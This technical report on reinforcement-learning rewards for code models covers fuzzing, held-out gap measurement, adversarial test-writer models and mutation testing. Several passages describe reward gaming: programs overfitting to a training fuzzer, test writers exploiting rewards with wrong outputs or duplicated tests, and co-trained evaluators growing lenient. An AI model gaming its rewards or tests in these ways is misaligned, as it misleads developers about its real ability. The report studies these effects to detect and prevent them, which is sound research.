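Hiding the inputs probably works less well over a long training run, because the rewards gradually reveal which behavior matters. Even a few pass-or-fail results can be enough for a narrow fix. Ahmed and colleagues hid the tests from Claude and told it only whether its program had passed. Of the 18 fixes that newly passed, 13 failed a separate set of held-out tests, compared with 14 of 22 when Claude could read the first set. Hidden classes of input must also stay within the program's contract.

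Designers can also replace the fuzzer periodically. They should do so between groups, so that GRPO only compares rollouts tested with the same fuzzer. If the new fuzzer omits a class of inputs that the old one covered, the model is no longer rewarded for handling that class and may stop writing guards it had learned to write. Keeping old fuzzers in rotation, or reusing inputs that exposed past failures, prevents this. The most extreme form of replacement is a generator that learns during training, so the inputs keep changing.

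### Measuring the gap with a held-out fuzzer

None of these remedies shows whether the programs have overfitted. For that, developers need a held-out fuzzer, which they use only for evaluation. The gap is

gap = survival rate on the training fuzzer − survival rate on the held-out fuzzer.

Zhao and colleagues use the same subtraction for visible and hidden tests. They treat any positive gap as a sign of gaming, which goes too far because a program can fail harder tests through an ordinary bug. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends reporting both scores and suggests also subtracting the gap that existed before training.

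For `split_batches`, both fuzzers draw list lengths from 0 to 99. The training fuzzer draws batch sizes from 1 to 10, and the held-out fuzzer draws them from −5 to 10. Suppose half of an untrained model's programs are correct, and the other half have the guard but drop partial batches. Training with a small length penalty then leaves only programs that split lists correctly but lack the guard.

| | Training fuzzer | Held-out fuzzer | Gap |
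|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.78 | −0.13 |
| After training | 1.00 | 0.69 | +0.31 |

The final gap of 0.31 understates the change. The held-out fuzzer was the easier one at the start, so the gap grew by 0.44. The separate scores also show that the held-out survival rate fell. If that rate had started at 0.50 and ended at the same value, it would have risen, but the final gap would still have been 0.31.

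Even the held-out score depends on its input distribution. Of the 16 sizes the held-out fuzzer draws, 6 are below 1. If real callers almost never use those sizes, the trained programs are more useful than the untrained ones. Reporting the survival rate separately for sizes below 1 and sizes of 1 or more avoids having to decide how much weight each class should get. Training raised the rate from 0.65 to 1.00 on sizes of 1 or more and lowered it from 1.00 to 0.17 on sizes below 1.

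The held-out fuzzer should come from a different source than the training fuzzer. Otherwise both may miss the same bugs, and a program that has overfit may score as well on one as on the other. Developers also have to keep the held-out fuzzer out of every training decision. If they use its score to choose between versions of the model, or add the failures it finds to the training inputs, they need a new held-out fuzzer for the next measurement.

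## Training a model to find failing inputs

A developer who replaces fuzzers by hand first has to notice that programs have started to fit the current one. A second model can take over the search if training rewards it for finding inputs on which the latest programs fail. In most published systems this second model, the test writer, produces whole tests, each an input with its expected output. The model that produces the programs is the code writer. A round of training usually goes like this:

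1. The code writer produces several programs for a task.
2. The test writer produces several sets of tests for the same task. In some systems it reads the programs first.
3. The training code runs a reference program on every test and discards the tests whose expected output is wrong.
4. It runs the programs on the remaining tests.
5. The test writer's reward rises with the number of programs that fail, and the code writer's reward rises with the number of tests its programs pass.
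6. GRPO updates one or both models, and the next round starts with the new versions.

Without the third step, the test writer could win every round by giving wrong expected outputs.

### UTRL

*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes UTRL, in which both models start as copies of Qwen3-4B. The test writer reads the task description but not the programs, and writes a suite T of about 12 tests. The training code keeps the valid tests V, which are those the reference program passes, and runs eight sampled programs on them. The rewards are:

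discrimination = (programs that fail at least one test in V) / 8

validity = |V| / max(|T|, 12)

reward for the suite = 0.85 × discrimination + 0.15 × validity

reward for a program = (tests in V that it passes) / |V|

The 12 in the validity reward stops a suite with one trivial test from earning that reward in full. When Lee and colleagues instead used the fraction of tests that were valid, the model collapsed to writing a few trivial tests.

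Suppose three of the eight versions of `split_batches` are correct, three drop partial batches and two lack the guard. A suite tests four items with a size of 2, five items with a size of 2, and a size of −1, and gives the right expected behavior for each. UTRL's harness counts any run that ends in an error as a failure, so the reference program fails the third test and the training code discards that test. The other two tests catch three programs, and the suite's reward is 0.85 × 3/8 + 0.15 × 2/12 = 0.34. The two programs without the guard pass both remaining tests and get full marks. Discarding tests that expect an error did no harm on UTRL's competition problems, but it would matter for tools.

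Adding nine more copies of the four-item test would raise the suite's reward to 0.46, because the formula counts each copy as a separate test. It would also raise the reward from 0.50 to 0.91 for a program that drops partial batches.

The test writer first trained for 50 steps against the original code writer. The code writer then trained for 330 steps against the frozen test writer, and the test writer trained for another 170. To measure the quality of the tests, Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write 32 programs for each of 945 competition problems and, for each problem, picked the program that passed the most generated tests. Without this selection, about 8% of the programs were correct. The last column of the table shows how closely scores from the generated tests followed scores from the benchmark's own tests for a larger pool of programs.

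| Source of the tests | Selected programs that were correct | Rank correlation with the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.8% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on existing tests | 11.7% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-4B, UTRL | 14.9% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B, UTRL | 15.0% | 0.83 |
| The benchmark itself | 20.3% | 1.00 |

The code writer solved 15.3% of the problems in one attempt, compared with 15.9% for a copy trained on the dataset's own tests and under 12% for a copy trained on tests from GPT-4o.

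Little of this came from training the two models against each other. The 14-billion-parameter test writer trained only against the original code writer, and the code writer trained against a test writer that didn't change. Only the smaller test writer's second round really tested adaptation. That round raised the share of selected programs that were correct by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on which model wrote the programs, and a third round brought no notable improvement.

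### ATGen

The test writer in *ATGen* reads one buggy program and writes one test for it, with input x and expected output y. Its reward is the sum of three equally weighted parts:

- accuracy: 1 if y equals the reference program's output on x
- attack: 1 if y is correct and the buggy program fails on x
- format: 1 if the answer has the required layout

When the test exposes the buggy program, ATGen looks for one that is harder to expose. It samples ordinary solutions to the same problem from GPT-4o-mini and keeps one that passes the new test but fails at least one human-written test. That program replaces the old one in the training data. The programs get harder to expose only through this selection, because ATGen doesn't train GPT-4o-mini or prompt it for deliberate bugs, which might not resemble natural mistakes.

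On 911 buggy programs, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a correct test that exposed the bug 14.4% of the time before training, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4-turbo. Training on a fixed set of buggy programs raised Qwen's rate to 34.0%, and adding the search for harder programs raised it to 37.0%. Here too, most of the gain came from training the test writer at all, rather than from the search. A code model trained on ATGen's tests also solved more benchmark problems than one trained on tests from an older generator, which is better evidence that ATGen's tests are useful than the model's higher training reward.

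The same paper compares rewards for the test writer. One version got credit for any input that exposed the bug, even if the expected output was wrong. Its inputs exposed the bug 62.6% of the time, but only 44.7% of its expected outputs were right. Another version got credit only if the input exposed the bug and the expected output was right. For that version, the figures were 47.5% and 67.7%. Both produced a usable test about 30% of the time. When fuzzing with a reference program that supplies the expected outputs, only the inputs matter, so the first version is clearly better.

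### CURE

CURE, from *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), trains a single model to write both programs and tests. For each problem it produces 16 of each, and the training code also has some trusted tests. A program counts as correct if it passes all of the trusted tests. The reward for a generated test is

- the number of wrong programs that fail it, if every correct program passes it
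- minus the number of wrong programs that pass it, otherwise.

Suppose 12 versions of `split_batches` are correct and four drop partial batches. A correct test that splits five items into batches of two gets +4, and one that splits four items into batches of two gets 0. A test that expects only two batches from five items gets −4, because the correct programs fail it and the faulty ones pass.

The rule comes from a model of how well tests pick out the better of two programs. Let p be the probability that a generated test is right, a the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and b the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. The average advantage that one test gives a correct program over a wrong one is

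μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b.

If μ is positive and the tests are independent, the probability that m tests fail to rank the correct program higher is at most roughly e^(−μ²m/8). Rewarding a test whenever all correct programs pass it raises p but does not control a or b. In an experiment with that simpler reward, a was 42.2% and b was 14.7%, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% for CURE's rule.

Across five benchmarks, CURE raised the share of correct tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points for models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The share of problems solved rose by 5.3 points with one attempt, and by 9.0 points when the model used its own tests to choose among 16 programs. CURE trains the code writer and the test writer together without making them compete. The code writer's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, not generated ones, so it gains nothing from weak generated tests.

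Lee and colleagues compared the two methods using the same base model and the same 4,500 training problems. Selecting programs with UTRL's tests gave a correct program for 14.1% of problems, compared with 9.7% for CURE's tests. UTRL used only one round in this comparison, so its advantage can't come from adaptation. It may come from rewarding the test suite as a whole, so that a second test for the same fault adds nothing to the discrimination reward.

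### R1-Fuzz

In *R1-Fuzz* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2025), the programs under test are existing software such as the PHP interpreter and the SQLite database. The model gets an input, the source code on the path to a branch that the input doesn't take, and a request for a new input that takes it. Rewarding only success would leave most attempts with nothing, so the reward also measures how close the new input came:

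| Result of the new input | Reward |
|---|---|
| Doesn't reach the function that contains the branch | Functions shared at the start of both paths / functions on the old path |
| Reaches the condition, but with the same outcome as before | 1 |
| Takes the new branch | 2 |
| Is a copy of the old input | 0.1 |

If the old path goes through four functions and the new path shares the first three before branching off, the reward is 0.75. A copy of the old input would otherwise earn a reward of 1.

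Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO on questions about ten programs. On 1,640 held-out questions about the same programs, training raised its number of correct first attempts from 145 to 830. OpenAI's much larger o4-mini got 583. In 24 hours of live fuzzing, where nobody knew whether a branch was reachable, the trained model's success rate was much lower, ranging from 0.8% on the Python interpreter to 23% on a smart-contract compiler.

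Adding the untrained model to the standard fuzzer AFL++ increased the code reached by about 21% on average across the ten programs, while adding the trained model increased it by about 36%. Runs with the trained model found 23 previously unknown bugs, compared with one in runs with the untrained model.

However, reaching a branch is only a step towards causing a failure. Like ordinary coverage guidance, this reward wouldn't encourage the model to try a partial batch on the faulty `split_batches`. Lin and colleagues rely on crashes to reveal bugs, and the programs don't adapt to the model.

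### Whether an adaptive opponent prevents overfitting

The argument for adapting the test writer is that programs then have no fixed set of tests to fit. Once they handle one class of inputs, the test writer can earn more reward by finding another that they fail on. This works only if the test writer can find the remaining faults and the model writing the programs doesn't lose what it learned earlier.

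The most direct evidence comes from *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which trained one model to write code and another to write tests at the same time, and let the test model read the code model's programs. *Code-A1* also used the trained test model to generate a fixed set of tests, then trained a new code model on them. The table shows the results for models with 1.5 billion parameters. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ use fuzzed tests from EvalPlus, so scoring programs on them is close to checking them with a held-out fuzzer.

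| Tests used in training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Average with BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 71.2% | 63.3% | 56.2% |
| Fixed set from the trained test writer | 71.7% | 64.4% | 56.8% |
| Live test writer | 72.7% | 63.3% | 57.0% |

Compared with training on a fixed set of tests, training against a model that kept changing the tests raised the score by a point on one fuzzed benchmark and lowered it by a point on the other. Better tests helped a little, but there is no clear sign that changing them during training reduced overfitting.

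Two-player training can also cycle, with old faults returning as new ones are fixed. Suppose the test writer concentrates on partial batches because that fault is common. With no tests for negative sizes, a small length penalty leads the programs to lose their guard against them. When the test writer switches to negative sizes, the guard returns, but no test now covers partial batches, so the old fault can come back. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes such cycles in game-playing agents, which may forget how to beat earlier versions of themselves. One remedy is to train against all past opponents equally, but this wastes time on weak ones. Another is to choose past opponents according to how often the current agent beats them.

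Code-A1 instead stores every test that the programs have failed, and half of a program's reward comes from the stored tests for that problem. Removing the store lowered the HumanEval+ score from 72.7% to 69.7%, although the MBPP+ score rose slightly. But Code-A1 deletes a stored test as soon as the programs pass it, so a fault that returns later is missed until the test writer finds it again. UTRL has no store, and it ran for only two or three rounds, which is too few to show whether it would cycle.

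A test writer may also settle on one kind of failure. Using more than ten of ATGen's tests to select programs helped little, which the paper attributes to a reward for finding one effective test. UTRL's discrimination reward favors suites that catch several faults, but it counts only faults that the current code writer makes. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an evaluator trained alongside a model can become more lenient toward that model and hide its weaknesses. It also describes a code repair method that counters drift by mixing real bugs into the training data.

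The most obvious way for a test writer to cheat is to give wrong expected outputs, and every system with a test writer guards against this. But a reward for valid tests has to be balanced with other rewards. Only 49.7% of UTRL's tests were valid when it was trained without a validity reward, compared with 64.3% when that was the only reward. In both cases, the tests were worse at selecting programs than when UTRL was trained with a mixture of rewards.

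Inputs outside the contract are harder to exclude. If `items` is the string `"hello"` and the size is 2, the reference `split_batches` returns `["he", "ll", "o"]`, while a correct program that builds each batch as a list returns lists of letters. The contract doesn't cover strings, but a test that requires the reference's output still counts as valid, and the other program loses marks for failing it. The test writer could learn to look for such differences. A separate program that checks inputs against the contract, like the one in Themis, would reject these inputs.

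Finally, one model can fall behind the other. After UTRL's code writer had trained, roughly 85% of its programs were still wrong. The test writer caught only 37.5% of all the code writer's programs at first and 44.7% after retraining, so it missed about half of the wrong ones. If no test suite in a group catches a wrong program, the discrimination rewards are all 0 and the suites' rewards differ only by validity.

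In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a weak model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got almost no reward for a long time when it had to produce counterexamples from the start. Their system, TCS, first rewards any correct test. Once about 75% of the tests are correct, it rewards only tests that expose a recent wrong program.

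### The trusted data that remains

| System | Source of the programs | Main safeguards | Trusted data needed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTRL | A second model, trained in turns | Validity reward with a minimum suite size | Reference program |
| ATGen | GPT-4o-mini, filtered but not trained | No attack reward for a wrong expected output | Reference program and tests |
| CURE | The same model | Penalty for tests that reject correct programs but accept wrong ones | Tests |
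| TCS | The same model | Correct tests first, counterexamples later | Reference program and tests |
| Code-A1 | A second model, trained at the same time | Validity reward, no repeated inputs, stored failures | Reference program |
| R1-Fuzz | Existing software | Low reward for copies, only branches known to be reachable | Neither, but it needs example inputs |

CURE describes its training as free of reference code, but Liang and colleagues point out that it still relies on reference supervision. The reward depends heavily on the quality of the trusted tests. Suppose the only trusted test for `split_batches` has four items and a size of 2. Of 16 programs, ten are correct, four drop partial batches and two always crash. CURE counts the first 14 as correct. A generated test with four items then gets +2, because only the crashing programs fail it. A correct test with five items, which exposes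 the dropped batches, gets 0 because it rejects four programs that CURE counted as correct.

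## How a mutation score is computed and what it predicts

A mutation score would have revealed how weak that trusted test was before training began. Computing one takes five steps:

1. Run the tests on the original program and remove any that fail. A test that fails at random would seem to kill mutants it can't detect, so Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, also removed unstable tests until each suite passed five times in a row.
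2. Make the mutants, each with one small edit, and discard any that don't compile.
3. Run the tests on every mutant, with a time limit in case an edited loop never ends.
4. Record a kill whenever a test fails on a mutant, whether through a failed assertion, an exception or a timeout.
5. Divide the number of killed mutants by the total number of mutants to get the mutation score.

### Mutation operators and the kill matrix

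A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of edit. The first five operators in the table are among those that Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) used in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* The last three come from PIT, a popular mutation tool for Java.

| Operator | Original | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | `i + size` | `i - size` |
| Relational | `size < 1` | `size <= 1` |
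| Conditional | `a and b` | `a or b` |
| Constant | `range(0, n)` | `range(1, n)` |
| Statement deletion | `count += 1` | (nothing) |
| Sign removal | `-x` | `x` |
| Empty return | `return batches` | `return []` |
| Call removal | `log.flush()` | (nothing) |

Five mutants of `split_batches` show how the score works. A kill matrix has a row for each mutant and a column for each test. The first test below is the visible one, and the other two are new.

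| Mutant | Four items, size 2 | Three items, size 1 | Three items, size −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard changed to `size <= 1` | | killed | |
| Guard changed to `size < 0` | | | |
| `range` starts at 1 | killed | killed | |
| `i+size` changed to `i-size` | killed | killed | |
| Guard deleted | | | killed |

The visible test kills two of the five mutants, for a score of 0.40. With all three tests, the score is 0.80. It can't go higher, because the mutant with `size < 0` is equivalent to the original. The two guards differ only when `size` is 0, and in that case `range` raises a `ValueError` anyway. With this mutant removed, the visible test scores 2/4, or 0.50, and the three tests together score 4/4.

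The matrix also shows which tests are redundant. The test with a size of 1 kills every mutant the visible test kills, so the visible test adds nothing to the score when both are in the suite. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes ordering tests by repeatedly picking the one that kills the most mutants not yet killed. For `split_batches`, this method would pick the test with a size of 1, then the one with a size of −1.

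### Why coverage is a weaker measure

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of its branches. Neither measures whether a test checks the result. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that asserts only that `f(x)` is not `None`. Such a test can run much of a function and still accept almost any wrong answer.

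Suppose a suite for `split_batches` has the visible test and a test that a size of 0 raises `ValueError`. Together they run every line and both branches of the guard, so coverage is 100%. But they kill only two of the four killable mutants, because the program without a guard raises the same error at size 0. If the tests made the same two calls but ignored any result or error, coverage would stay at 100% and the mutation score would fall to 0.

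Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, report that a model's tests for one Java method ran every line and branch but killed only 4% of the mutants. This case is extreme, and the average gap between coverage and mutation score is much smaller. The table shows results for 204 Java methods from the HumanEval benchmark and solutions to LeetCode problems. EvoSuite is an older tool that searches for tests with high coverage, and MutGen is the system the paper introduces.

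| Source of the tests | HumanEval: line coverage | HumanEval: mutation score | LeetCode: line coverage | LeetCode: mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 95.6% | 69.5% | 99.0% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.3, ordinary prompt | 96.2% | 77.9% | 96.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.3 with MutGen | 98.3% | 89.5% | 98.4% | 89.1% |

EvoSuite had the best average coverage on the LeetCode methods but the worst average mutation score. These averages leave out methods on which EvoSuite and MutGen both killed every mutant, so the gap is probably smaller for Java methods in general.

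MutGen gives the model a list of mutants that the current tests miss and prompts it to write tests that kill them. In a function that checks dates, one mutant changed `day < 1` to `day <= 1`, which makes the function reject the first of the month. The model had tended to test day 0 and days well inside the month, but only a test of day 1 kills this mutant. After four rounds, the tests killed 93.3% of all HumanEval mutants and 94.7% of all LeetCode mutants. MutGen also replaces the code's comments with a short summary, and omitting this step lowered the scores more than omitting the list.

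When an assertion fails on the original program, MutGen prompts the model to replace the expected value with the value the program returned, so a faulty output can become the expected value in the test.

Newer results for Python also show a weak link between coverage and mutation score. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that mutation score had a correlation of only 0.11 with line coverage and 0.10 with branch coverage. However, nearly all the suites had close to 100% coverage, and so little variation limits how strongly coverage could correlate with mutation score. Coverage is still useful for identifying a suite that never runs half of the program, but not for ranking suites that all run nearly everything.

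### Equivalent, duplicate and trivial mutants

Whether a mutant is equivalent depends on what counts as behavior. At size 0, the reference program's error message is "size must be at least 1", while the mutant with `size < 0` gives Python's own message about `range`. A test that checks the message would kill this mutant but also reject correct programs that word the error differently. Leaving the mutant in the score therefore gives an agent a reason to test details that the contract doesn't mention.

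It would be convenient to remove equivalent mutants automatically, but no program can identify them all. Consider this function, where `p` can be any program:

```python
def f():
    p()
    return 0
```

Suppose a function runs a program `p` and then returns 0, and a mutant returns 1 instead. If `p` eventually stops, the two return different values. If `p` runs forever, neither returns anything, so the mutant is equivalent. A checker that could always recognize equivalence could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A checker can still succeed on particular programs, and a few lines of reasoning were enough to settle the question for `split_batches`.

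Papadakis and colleagues used a large pool of tests to decide which mutants to treat as equivalent. Training code could use a fuzzer in the same way and remove every mutant whose output matches the original's on all the inputs the fuzzer tries. The mutation score would then leave out any mutant that differs from the original only on other inputs. If the fuzzer drew only sizes from 1 to 10, the training code would remove the mutant without a guard along with the equivalent one, and a test with a size of −1 would earn nothing.

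Duplicate mutants distort the score because it counts one fault several times. Wang, Deng and colleagues divide by the number of compilable mutants minus the duplicates, but they count only textually identical programs as duplicates. Their method would keep both `size <= 1` and `size < 2`, which reject the same whole numbers, and a test with a size of 1 would get two kills for finding one fault.

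A trivial mutant is one that almost any test kills. Two of the five `split_batches` mutants, the one where `range` starts at 1 and the one with `i-size`, are trivial because they give a wrong result for every non-empty list. Ten more mutants like these would raise the visible test's score from 2/4 (0.50) to 12/14 (0.86), although the test would catch nothing new of interest.

These distortions affect GRPO differently. If the mutation score is the whole reward and all the suites in a group face the same mutants, equivalent mutants scale every score down by the same factor. Mutants that every suite kills compress the scores evenly towards 1. Both effects cancel when GRPO computes the advantages. Duplicate mutants do change them, because they give extra weight to whichever suites catch the repeated fault.

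Using fewer mutants can limit duplication. The system in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) shows developers a single mutant per line, on the hypothesis that if it survives, most other mutants of that line would too. The hypothesis holds for `split_batches` with only the visible test, where all three mutants of the guard survive and both mutants of the last line die. It fails once the suite includes a test with a size of −1, because that test kills the mutant without a guard but not the one with `size <= 1`.

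### Whether mutants can stand in for real faults

A high mutation score is useful only if tests that kill mutants also catch real mistakes. The traditional argument that they do rests on two hypotheses. The competent-programmer hypothesis is that people who understand a task write programs that are nearly right. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues state it in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* as the assumption that a wrong program is "close" to a correct one. The coupling hypothesis, proposed in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), is that tests that uncover simple errors often also uncover much more complex ones.

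*A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) describes good evidence for the coupling effect but mixed evidence for the competent programmer hypothesis. One earlier study found that mutants resembled real bugs, while another found significant differences between them.

Coupling doesn't always hold, even for a tool as small as `split_batches`. The three tests in the kill matrix kill every mutant that a test can kill, but the version that drops partial batches passes all three tests. None of the operators in the table seems to produce a mutant that only a partial batch would expose. The faulty version computes the batches differently, so it is several edits away from the reference.

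Just and colleagues measured how often this happens with 357 real faults from five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' test suite with and without the test that exposes it. For 73% of the faults, the exposing test also killed at least one mutant that the other tests missed. Imitating 32 of the remaining 95 faults would require stronger or new operators, such as one that swaps two arguments of the same type. No obvious operator would imitate the other 63. The developers fixed 37 of those by changing or rewriting an algorithm, and the faulty `split_batches` needs the same kind of fix.

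Part of the coupling comes from running more code. Exposing tests that ran new statements killed an average of 28 more mutants, compared with two more for those that ran no new statements, 40% of which killed no more mutants. Just and colleagues also examined 35,141 automatically generated test suites. A suite's mutation score usually correlated moderately or strongly with whether the suite caught the real fault, and for four of the five programs this correlation was significantly stronger than the one for statement coverage.

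### The argument over suite size

These correlations didn't account for the number of tests. A larger suite tends to kill more mutants and catch more faults, which would produce a correlation even if mutation score didn't predict fault detection among suites of the same size. Papadakis and colleagues tested this on real faults in Java and C programs by drawing thousands of random suites from large pools of tests. When the suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of equal size, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

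Test suites with the highest mutation scores can be more likely to catch faults even when the correlation across all suites is weak. Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores with random suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites were more likely to catch the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java faults and 46 for the C faults. There was no significant improvement for 40% of the Java faults and 13% of the C faults.

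They attribute the weak correlations to irrelevant mutants. To measure how closely a mutant resembles a fault, they used the Ochiai coefficient:

similarity = tests that fail on both / √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the fault)

Half of the faults had at least one mutant with a similarity of 0.9 or more, but only about 1% of all mutants were above 0.5. Even 0.5 can be a lenient threshold. Across the 50 combinations of list lengths from 0 to 9 and sizes from 1 to 5, the mutant where `range` starts at 1 fails on 45, including all 26 that expose the dropped batch, so its similarity to the fault is 0.76. The visible test kills that mutant but misses the fault.

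Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, object to drawing random suites of a fixed size. Killing more mutants normally takes more tests, and small suites with high scores hardly exist in practice, so they argue that experimenters shouldn't treat size as a separate cause and hold it constant. They built their own suites one test at a time, keeping a test only if it raised coverage or killed another mutant. The suites built to kill mutants caught more faults on average, but they were also much larger. The criticism of fixed-size sampling seems right, but a model might still raise its mutation score just by writing more tests.

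The objection about size matters only when the suites differ in size. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) makes this distinction for its own results. Some of its experiments used the same tests with different ways of setting the expected values, so size couldn't explain the differences. Another compared a suite of 43 tests with one of 1,708, and there the paper also reports kills per test. Suites in a GRPO group usually differ in size too, so both the mutation score and kills per test are worth recording in training.

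### Evidence from tests that language models write

The most relevant study so far is *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* by Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026). They had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Two of the models were run both with and without extended reasoning, which made 13 set-ups. The models read the corrected version of each method, and a suite caught the bug if at least one of its tests passed on that version and failed on the buggy one. The table shows how well four measures, averaged over the methods, predicted which set-ups caught the most bugs.

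| Measure | Correlation with share of bugs caught |
|---|---|
| Mutation score | 0.86 |
| Branch coverage | 0.86 |
| Statement coverage | 0.62 |
| Normalized mutation score | 0.49 |

The normalized score counts only mutants in code that the tests run, so a suite that runs just one line can score 1.00 if it catches every mutant in that line. Its correlation with the share of bugs caught was not statistically significant. The ordinary mutation score still correlated with that share when every suite had the same number of tests, at 0.70 for three tests, 0.70 for five and 0.83 for ten. Suite size itself had little connection with the share of bugs caught.

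Branch coverage did as well as the mutation score in this study, so the results don't show that mutation testing is worth the extra computation for choosing between models. The study also had only 13 data points, too few to detect a modest difference between the two measures.

Within a single model, the correlation between mutation score and bugs caught was weak. Each set-up wrote only one suite from the corrected version of each method, so the within-model figures come from comparing suites for different methods. In training, GRPO compares several suites that one model wrote for the same program, and this experiment doesn't show how well the mutation score ranks those. The experiments by Papadakis and colleagues are closer to GRPO's comparison, although people and older tools wrote their tests.

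Zhao and colleagues also gave the models the buggy versions. One method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they had the same contents, but the buggy version returned false when they were stored as different types. A model that read this version wrote a test requiring the wrong answer. Coverage on the buggy code correlated only weakly with catching the bug. The researchers didn't calculate mutation scores for these suites, because mutation testing first removes any test that fails on the unmutated program, which here would include the tests that expose the bug.

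## Rule-based mutants compared with mutants written by language models

The mutants that Just, Papadakis and their colleagues studied came from fixed edit rules, and some real faults had no mutant like them. A language model can write less regular mutants. For `split_batches`, it might change the last line to this:

```python
    return [items[i:i+size] for i in range(0, len(items) - size + 1, size)]
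```

This mutant drops every partial batch, as the faulty version does, and passes all three tests in the kill matrix. It differs from the reference program in only one line, but an edit rule would have to insert `- size + 1` in the right place to produce it. A rule that inserted such expressions everywhere would produce a huge number of useless mutants.

### Two ways to make mutants

A rule-based tool for Python, such as mutmut or Cosmic Ray, parses the program into a syntax tree, whose nodes are statements, expressions and their parts. It visits each node and, wherever one of its mutation operators applies, makes a copy of the program with that node changed.

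Rule-based tools keep their lists of rules short because every new rule adds mutants for the tests to run on, as Tip, Bell and Schäfer (2024) point out in *LLMorpheus*. StrykerJS, one such tool for JavaScript, has only 20 rules for changing function calls, so it can't imitate most bugs in which a programmer called the wrong function.

The tool LLMorpheus replaces one piece of the code, such as a condition, a loop header or an argument, with a placeholder. It shows a language model the surrounding code and the original piece, and asks for three buggy replacements that would change the program's behavior. LLMorpheus then discards replacements that match the original, repeat an earlier one or don't parse, and StrykerJS runs the tests on the rest. With CodeLlama 34B, 1.6% of 9,967 candidates matched the original, 2.1% were repeats and 29.0% didn't parse, which left 6,712 mutants.

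Some mutants written by language models look like mistakes a person would make. In a library that compresses folders, one mutant checked for write access to a folder instead of read access. The library once had a similar bug, which made it require write access it didn't need. Another mutant waited for the `end` event instead of `close`.

LLMut, from *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), prompts the model with a whole Java method, six real bugs with their fixes as examples, and a request for about one mutant per line.

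Both kinds of mutant can do damage when they run. Tip and colleagues left out a file-system library because its mutants corrupted files on their machine. Training code that mutates an agent's tools should therefore run every mutant in a sandbox.

### Validity and resemblance to real faults

Wang, Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on 851 real Java bugs. For each bug, they made mutants of the fixed program and ran the tests that expose the bug on them. In the table, a bug is matched if those tests kill at least one mutant, and a mutant is coupled if at least one of those tests kills it. PIT and Major are rule-based.

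| Tool | Mutants that compile | Duplicates | Bugs matched | Mutants coupled | Seconds to make one mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 100% | 0% | 40.1% | 23.5% | 0.02 |
| Major | 97% | 0% | 66.9% | 38.9% | 0.08 |
| LLMorpheus with GPT-4o | 67.8% | 7.1% | 68.5% | 51.7% | 3.41 |
| LLMut with GPT-4o | 76.4% | 7.8% | 89.9% | 50.6% | 1.31 |
| LLMut with StarChat | 16.4% | 12.8% | 38.5% | 34.0% | 7.53 |

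By the study's overall averages, language models matched 1.75 times as many bugs as older tools, a ratio that later work rounds to 1.8. That ratio overstates the advantage over a good rule-based tool. LLMut with GPT-4o matched about 1.3 times as many bugs as Major. The overall averages seem to weight each tool by its number of mutants, and PIT made 83% of the older tools' mutants. PIT also made more than ten times as many mutants as LLMut, so the number of mutants doesn't explain the language models' lead.

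The variety of the mutants probably explains more of it. Mutants from LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 introduced 49 kinds of syntax node that the original code didn't have, while Major's introduced two. Some of the bugs are old enough that the models may have seen them in training, so the study also used 246 bugs from programming contests held in 2024.

Model-written mutants most often failed to compile because they called methods that don't exist or had broken code structure. Python doesn't catch the first kind of error before the code runs, so a mutant that calls a missing function crashes as soon as a test reaches that line, which makes it a trivial mutant. A filter for Python should therefore run each mutant on a few ordinary inputs and discard those that always crash.

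Wang, Deng and colleagues identified another weakness: models often return far fewer mutants than requested. With LLMut's prompt, GPT-4o returned 14% of the requested mutants on one set of bugs and 6% on another. It matched 29.9% and 7.4% of the bugs in those sets, far below the 89.9% reported in the original study.

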